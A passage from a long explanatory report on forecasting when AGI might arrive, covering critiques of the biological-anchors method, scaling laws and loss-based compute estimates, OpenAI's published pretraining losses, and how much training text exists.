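Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this whole approach to estimation. Evolution makes random changes to genomes and keeps the ones that survive. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates which way to change each parameter. A child's brain learns in another way. He argues that these processes use computation so differently that we can't estimate how much one will need from how much another needed. He also expected a new AI technique to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra forecast.

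Yudkowsky also points to past estimates of this kind. In 1988 Moravec used his estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky expects that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra doesn't make about how developers will build such a system. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the weaknesses critics have found in the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when such a system will arrive. Alexander adds that a new method can count as algorithmic progress. With unlimited computation, a program could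 already play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so any cleverer program does the same job with fewer FLOP. But he also offers an analogy that supports Yudkowsky, in which a Victorian scientist expects to reach space by building ever larger ships. People could in principle stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it, but knowing the length required does little to help predict when they will reach space.

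Karnofsky's defence works best for the evolution anchor, since evolution did produce human intelligence. But 10^41 FLOP is so far out of reach that this anchor hardly affects the forecast date, which depends mostly on the neural-network anchors. Nothing in nature has ever trained a network of that kind, and those anchors rest on a guess about the horizon and a scaling law extrapolated to a model over a thousand times larger than GPT-3. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against the neural-network anchors.

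David Roodman, an economist who reviewed Cotra's draft in 2020, was most critical of its "ecumenical" approach, which mixes anchors that contradict each other (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). If a lifetime's computation is the right guide, evolution's is wrong by many orders of magnitude, and averaging the two doesn't show which to believe.

### The brain figure under the anchors

All the anchors depend on an estimate of computation in nervous systems, and the lifetime anchor is directly proportional to the estimate for the human brain. One reader of Cotra's 2022 revision preferred 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, which makes a lifetime 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3's training took. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s makes a lifetime 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP.

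The neural-network anchors are more sensitive to the brain figure, because a larger model takes more computation per example and also needs more examples. By Cotra's formula, a tenfold change in the brain figure changes the training total about 60-fold (10 to the power of 1.8). Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the short-horizon median runs from about 2.5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^34 FLOP. With 2020's algorithms, Colossus 2 would need about 66 days for the lowest total and about three million years for the highest.

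Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* also disagreed about whether a network should be the size of a brain. One suggested that evolution may have made the brain larger than a computer would need to be, because a brain can't get more data without living longer or sensing faster. A smaller network with more data might do as well. Another reader objected that a larger network learns more from each new example, and that learning quickly is much of what people mean by intelligence.

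They also disagreed about the lifetime anchor. One argued that a newborn's brain is more like a network that evolution has already trained, so counting only a lifetime's computation leaves out most of the training. The reply was that the genome is tiny compared with the roughly 10^15 bits that reach a person's senses in 30 years. But a small amount of information can take a lot of searching to find, which is why Cotra's genome anchor requires 3 × 10^33 FLOP for just 750 megabytes.

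### How the forecasts have done

In February 2026, Alexander compared the forecast with what had happened since, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* His figures came from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which uses data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. Their larger error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. They also made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected.

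Growth of 30 percent a year for six years multiplies efficiency by about five, while tripling every year multiplies it by about 730. Cotra had relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't work directly on a task that no system can yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

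People had noticed that Cotra's forecast for algorithms was weak. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that her overall forecast depended on chips continuing to improve, but he also pointed out that the part about algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that she should have used a range of rates instead of a single value. In 2022 a reader asked her whether efficiency might be doubling every year. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later noted that none of the changes she made that year simply raised the rate.

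Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI with Epoch's numbers. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be Crox's report card, shows that faster growth accounts for only part of the change from the model's original date of 2040. Its growth figures differ slightly from those Alexander uses. Raising growth from the original 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold moves the date to late 2034. The date reaches about 2030 only if the training requirement is also cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

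The lower requirement is based on AI systems of late 2024 rather than on biology. The estimate assumes that these systems, with an estimated 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1 percent of tasks, so it would take a little over five more than automating 2.5 percent. The 2.5 percent is a judgement that, according to the post, is hard to ground in evidence. The post's conservative scenario, which assumes 1 percent and a wider gap to full automation, requires 10^35 FLOP.

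The horizon assumption is harder to check. Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example, whereas the evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task a finished model can do. Alexander thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI could already do tasks that take people hours and still wasn't AGI. But if a model trained mostly to predict the next word can do those tasks, that is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training can produce the ability to do long tasks.

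Alexander sees the episode as a near miss, in which a good model failed because of one bad number. He also argues that the new method Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. A rebuttal on LessWrong disputed both claims, citing models that use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas training compute had grown about a hundredfold between earlier generations. Much of the recent progress therefore came from something Cotra's model didn't include. One reply was that the gain from extra computation before answering is limited, because running a model for long enough costs more than hiring a person.

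The rebuttal also defended Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors. A rough estimate built from five inputs, each wrong by a factor of two, will typically be off by less than a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel. That doesn't hold if even one input has no connection to reality, and the rebuttal cited the nematodes as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors hardly matter, since keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. The objection about nematodes then has little effect on the forecast date, but the forecast depends on a single anchor that nobody has tested.

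Events have so far tested only the claims about how fast supply grows, not the estimates of how much computation AGI requires. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, the 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP that the Colossus 2 data centre could perform in 90 days is equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 250 times the adjusted lifetime median and a quarter of the short-horizon median. It falls short of the medium-horizon median by a factor of 12,000 and of Davidson's 10^36 by a factor of 400,000. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the first gap in about four years and the second in about five and a half, if it lasted that long and if the efficiency gains apply to everything an AGI has to learn.

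## Training estimates from scaling laws

Cotra's neural-network anchors relied partly on a scaling law from experiments on real networks. An estimate can also rest on scaling laws alone, without an estimate of the brain's computation. Researchers measure how a language model's errors shrink as its training compute grows, extend the curve, and decide what level of error would be low enough for AGI. There is good evidence for the curve, but only very weak evidence that any particular level of error would be low enough.

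### Fitting the curve

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that does come next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its overall loss is the average over text that developers kept out of training. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the loss. The perplexity in this example is 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

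To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, record the final loss of each, and fit an equation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When data was plentiful, the loss of a model with N parameters followed

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

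so doubling the size cut the loss by about 5 percent. They found similar formulas for data and for training compute. None of these can hold forever, because they would eventually take the loss to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would begin to contradict each other at a loss of about 1.7, and guessed that this might be near the unpredictability of text itself.

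Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built that limit into the equation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Here is what they give for three models:

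| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, already had a small size penalty, so making it larger would have achieved little. The two papers disagreed about how to divide extra computation between model size and data. With ten times as much computation, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann's team would have multiplied both by about 3.2. DeepMind tested Hoffmann's rule by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's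 60 percent. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) traced the disagreement to technical details of Kaplan's experiments, such as leaving the network's last layer out of the count of operations.

At Chinchilla's training compute, the 2022 constants give a best ratio of about 90 tokens per parameter, but the paper's other two methods gave about 20, which is what DeepMind used. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from one of the published charts and refitted the equation. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, which puts the best ratio at about 18. The two sets of constants predict similar losses within the range of the experiments, but their predictions diverge far outside it.

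### From parameters to FLOP

A scaling law becomes an estimate of computation through one more rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Running a token through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards from the error, which takes two more multiplications of the same size at each layer. One calculates how the layer's parameters should change, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. These add 4 FLOP per parameter, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

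The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant for very long texts. For a model such as Kimi K2.6, N should be the 32 billion parameters it uses for each token, not the trillion it stores.

Suppose a developer wants a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token. At 20 tokens per parameter it needs 20 trillion tokens, and

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

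Colossus 2, at 40 percent utilisation, would take a little over three days. Because the data grows in proportion to the model, the total computation rises with the square of the model's size. The 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP that Colossus 2 could do in 90 days would train a model about five times larger, with 5.3 trillion parameters, on 106 trillion tokens.

Each further reduction in loss takes much more computation. With the 2022 constants, and with computation divided optimally between model size and data, the gap between the loss and E is proportional to training compute to the power of −0.154. Ten times the computation shrinks the gap by 30 percent, and halving it takes about 90 times the computation.

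### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI propose a way to estimate a training requirement from this curve. They ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If a model's writing is indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the intellectual work of writing one.

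The argument depends on a fact from information theory. The gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss, L − E, is the average amount of evidence that each token gives about who wrote the text. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely each token would be from a human and from the model. The judge starts at even odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities at every token. When a person is the author, the logarithm of the odds rises by L − E per token on average. To be 90 percent sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so

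tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

For Chinchilla the gap is about 0.25, so the ideal judge needs only about nine tokens. A human judge knows neither set of probabilities and needs much more text. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply by a "slowdown" factor, s. If human judges are to remain unsure after K tokens, the gap must be no larger than

L − E = 2.2 × s / K

and the scaling law then gives the training compute that achieves it. The table works this out for K = 10,000 tokens, roughly a scientific paper, with both sets of constants.

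| Slowdown of human judges | FLOP, 2022 constants | FLOP, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10^37 | 1 × 10^34 |
| 50 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^28 |

Colossus 2 would take about two and a half years to reach the lowest figure and about 22,000 years to reach the middle one in the 2022 column. Nobody has a precise value for the slowdown, and with the 2022 constants, a tenfold increase in it changes the requirement by a factor of three million. A tenfold increase in the length of the text changes it by the same factor in the opposite direction. These ranges are about as wide as those from biological anchors, although this method uses no biology.

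### Is it an upper bound?

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, because imitating people perfectly is harder than doing their work. Readers can often recognise a chatbot's prose within a paragraph even if the chatbot has solved the problem, and an ideal judge would notice habits of punctuation that have nothing to do with competence. The estimate also uses constants that describe the algorithms of 2022. If efficiency has tripled every year since, as Epoch AI's figures in the previous section suggest, the estimate falls from 3 × 10^32 FLOP to about 4 × 10^30, which is still about 1,100 times what Colossus 2 could do in 90 days.

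The bound could fail, however, because it relies on human judges. A person reading a paper usually can't repeat the experiment. A model that invented plausible measurements might satisfy readers for 10,000 tokens without being able to do the research, whereas an ideal judge would eventually notice that the results were wrong. A larger slowdown factor lowers the requirement but makes passing weaker evidence of ability. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so the few that contain the decisive step of a proof barely affect it. Ordinary text also contains few records of people working on one problem for months.

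The extrapolation is also very large. At a slowdown of 50, the required gap is 0.011, while the values of E in the two fits differ by 0.13, twelve times as much. No experiment has come close to testing whether the curve keeps its shape that near to E. With the 2022 constants, reaching that gap would take about 2 × 10^17 tokens, which is 600,000 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on and far more text than people have written.

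### Requirements in GATE and the AI Futures Model

Economic models of automation also need a training requirement, but they don't have to derive it from loss. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, the user sets how much effective compute it would take to automate every task. GATE can therefore show how investment and growth would respond to a given requirement, but its results are not evidence that the requirement is correct.

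The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases the compute requirement in its *AI Futures Model* on what trained systems can do. It starts from METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The forecasters fit a relationship between this horizon and effective compute, then extend it to the horizon they think is needed for an "automated coder", a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Later milestones, closer to AGI, depend on further assumptions about research skill.

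METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year over the same period, each doubling of the horizon took about four times as much effective compute as the last. A horizon 100 times longer is 6.6 doublings away, so it would take roughly 10,000 times as much. Users of the model can also assume that doublings get easier, since someone who can manage a one-year project may need little extra skill for a two-year one. If each doubling takes 10 percent fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last, the same hundredfold increase takes only about 1,000 times as much.

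This approach avoids judging intelligence by the predictability of text. But it requires judging how long a horizon is enough and whether success on METR's well-defined tasks carries over to messier work, and the data can't settle either question.

### OpenAI's loss record

Until recently, outsiders could apply scaling laws only to small or old models, because leading developers kept their losses secret. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They are for base models, which have been through pretraining (learning to predict a large body of text) but not the later stages that make them useful assistants. OpenAI measures these losses on its internal code. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the values are well below those in the 2022 paper and can't be compared with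 them.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). Pachocki reports that models became capable of transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and the breakthroughs started when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a loss in that range would mean about as much uncertainty per token as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

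METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window would take about five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. The first line also averages over very uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that there is little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

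Even the bottom of that range would be surprising under an ordinary scaling law. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss should fall by less each year. To make the slope seven times steeper, a developer would have to add at least seven times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute each year, such as 3.5 instead of 0.5.

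### Catching up, speeding up or mismeasuring

No developer could expand its hardware at that pace for long, which makes a one-off jump more plausible than a new permanent rate. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a LessWrong user, proposes that OpenAI caught up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Its research and hardware kept improving during that time, gw suggests, and OpenAI applied all the improvements at once when it solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together, and METR's line bends at almost exactly that point. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

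OpenAI's account is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI helped design the most recent models. Anthropic's record also fits. The company published its loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that METR found it too seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR suggests that the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had less to catch up on. But catching up wouldn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all.

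Some of the bend may not be real. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. He also raises the concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. The change came too early to cause a bend in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and so made the bend look too sharp.

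The choice of test text also matters, because a model can get better at predicting one company's code by training on more code of that kind, without improving at much else. Comparing different companies' models on the same text would help detect this, and there is one such result so far. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokens and measured a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers that use different tokens would have to report the loss per byte of text instead.

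### From loss to ability

Even if the record is accurate, it gives a training requirement for AGI only if someone can name the loss at which AGI would appear. OpenAI had years of private data and couldn't do this even for more modest abilities. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance that the abilities would appear at those thresholds, and Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth predicted which ability would appear at which point on the graph. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, and one company's models give only a handful of points. Mowshowitz observes that the match also doesn't show that lower loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time.

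Base-model loss also doesn't measure much of what makes current systems capable. After pretraining, developers teach models to reason at length before answering. They do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The base model's loss reflects neither this training nor the reasoning. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this argument in his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he gives for four OpenAI models. The score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

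| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

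Loss and capability have also started improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. One of its four measures, in which models get only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's similar one shows a break at that point. However, METR's study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises, found that progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate.

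Three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis on 5 December to explain this. They suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, and that scores on benchmarks that don't limit output length depend on both abilities. If they are right, models can reach the same score with different mixtures of pretraining and reasoning, and no single loss corresponds to AGI. A requirement based on pretraining alone would then be too high for a system that reasons well, and would omit the computation used to teach it to reason.

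The record doesn't include the irreducible loss, and Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know it. Its value greatly affects any estimate of computation. The step from 0.76 to 0.69 can illustrate this if we assume that the gap above the irreducible loss shrinks with compute at the rate in the 2022 paper. It is only an illustration because that rate is for different text.

| Assumed floor | Share of the remaining gap that the step removes | Increase in effective compute |
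|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2 times |
| 0.50 | 27% | 8 times |
| 0.60 | 44% | 40 times |
| 0.65 | 64% | 700 times |

The floor must be above zero, since even a perfect model could not predict every token of OpenAI's code with certainty, but the published losses don't show which row is closest. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, loss will fall more slowly but each small reduction will bring a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, the steps that take the most compute could also be the most valuable, and extending the past three years of losses in a straight line would be a poor way to predict either the compute needed or the value gained.

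## How much data is needed and how much exists

A developer with enough computing power to train an AGI might still not have enough text. Under the scaling laws in the previous section, a bigger training run needs more tokens as well as a bigger model, and the amount of text people have written is limited.

### Tokens for a run of a given size

At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a run of C FLOP with r tokens per parameter needs

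tokens = √(r × C / 6)

At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^27 FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens and a run of 10^29 FLOP needs 580 trillion. The data grows only tenfold when computation grows a hundredfold, because the model grows too. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Most developers use more tokens than this ratio suggests. Training a smaller model for longer takes more computation to reach a given quality, but the model then takes less computation to run, which matters if millions of people will use it. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

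Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, raise the number further. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A compute-optimal model that used all its parameters for every token would have needed only 5.7 trillion tokens for the same amount of computation.

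| Training policy | Tokens per parameter in use | Tokens for 10^27 FLOP | Tokens for 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 | 58 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Overtrained fivefold | 100 | 130 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| Overtrained tenfold, like Llama 3 70B | 200 | 180 trillion | 1,800 trillion |
| Sparse, at DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratio | 675 | 340 trillion | 3,400 trillion |

The last row assumes that the ratio stays the same in much larger runs, which nobody has shown. A developer short of text could use more parameters per token, but the model would take more computation to run.

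### Counting the text on the web

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024, and a 2024 revision moved the date to 2028.

The revised count starts from Google's search index, estimated at 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

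Experiments with filtering suggest that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of web text without making the model worse. But a model can also learn from the same text more than once, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) count as multiplying the stock by three to five. After both adjustments, they estimate the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes repetition, so developers can't increase it by repeating the text. The usable text without repeats is probably between 50 and 200 trillion tokens.

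The forecast changed mainly because researchers learned to get more out of existing text. The 2022 version put the total amount of good data at 10 trillion tokens, on the assumption that about half of it was web pages and half was curated works such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it another two- to fivefold.

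To forecast when the text would run out, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One assumed that training sets, which held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. The other derived the number of tokens from expected growth in computing power. They gave an 80 percent chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. At the median date, 2028, the run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers overtrained fivefold, the stock would run out a year earlier, with a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, less than twice what Colossus 2 could do in 90 days.

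### Where the forecast stands

Training sets that grew 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens would reach 58 trillion in 2026, which is larger than any that developers have disclosed. The table draws on *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a list of open models that runs to February, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* for DeepSeek, and Microsoft AI (2026) for Microsoft's model.

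| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, including images |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 30 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |

On these figures, the largest training sets have not grown since early 2025 and are about an eighth of the estimated stock. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose the size of theirs, so the true maximum could be considerably higher.

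Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University, quoted in 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, believes that language models have already been trained on most of the public web and that collecting more now mainly adds duplicates and recycled text. His view is more consistent with an estimate of 300 trillion tokens if developers depend on Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this archive holds 130 trillion tokens and that filtering would leave 13 to 52 trillion, about the size of the training sets in the table. The rest of the indexed web is larger, but developers would have to collect it themselves.

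Data shortages are also worse in some languages. Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese makes up the same share of web text, the indexed web has about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering.

钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies have been buying used books in bulk, with single orders of up to a million volumes. At around 100,000 tokens a book, a million books contain 0.1 trillion tokens, or 0.3 percent of DeepSeek's training set, so the companies must want them for their quality. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

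Progress would continue for a time after developers ran out of new text, because they can keep enlarging the model while the data stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off.

### Using the same text again

The standard experiments on repetition are by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one test, a model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula in which U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, are worth

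U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. The table shows what this gives for different numbers of passes.

| Passes through the text | Worth, in passes over fresh text | Value of one more repeated token, relative to a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 37% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |

However many passes the developer makes, the total can never exceed 16 times the original text.

Even that is probably too generous. Under the formula, extra passes never make a model worse, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that after enough passes a model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

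Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. At that average, five passes over a text are worth one pass over three times as much fresh text, and ten passes are worth one over 5.5 times as much. These multiples are close to the three- to fivefold allowance in Epoch's count.

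They found that, with the same training text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. A model with trillions of parameters might tolerate hardly any repetition unless the supply of unique text also grew, though this extrapolates across three orders of magnitude in model size.

Better training methods can also help a model learn more from each token. Kim and colleagues used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorising, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. They worked with only 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computation, though their fitted curves suggest the advantage would persist with more data.

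Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has matched DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting private code with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. Since FLOP is proportional to parameters times tokens, Magic must have used fewer tokens, fewer active parameters, or both. Magic doesn't say how much each contributed, so its result doesn't show that it used a fiftieth of the data.

### Other data that people have already made

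Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to 1,350 trillion, assuming about 30 tokens per image or second of video. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of raw text would quadruple the stock, but would delay exhaustion by only about 20 months if training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. Developers already use such data. For example, Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text.

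Training on one kind of text can also make a model better at another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested only on ordinary language. Scientific instruments produce far more data than people write, but there is little evidence that training on genome sequences, for example, would make a language model better at anything except genomics.

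Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of private text. Using it would delay running out of training text by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of it, because training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy and the text belongs to competing companies.

### Text written by models

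Models can generate as much text as anyone will pay for. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output may learn the other model's mistakes.

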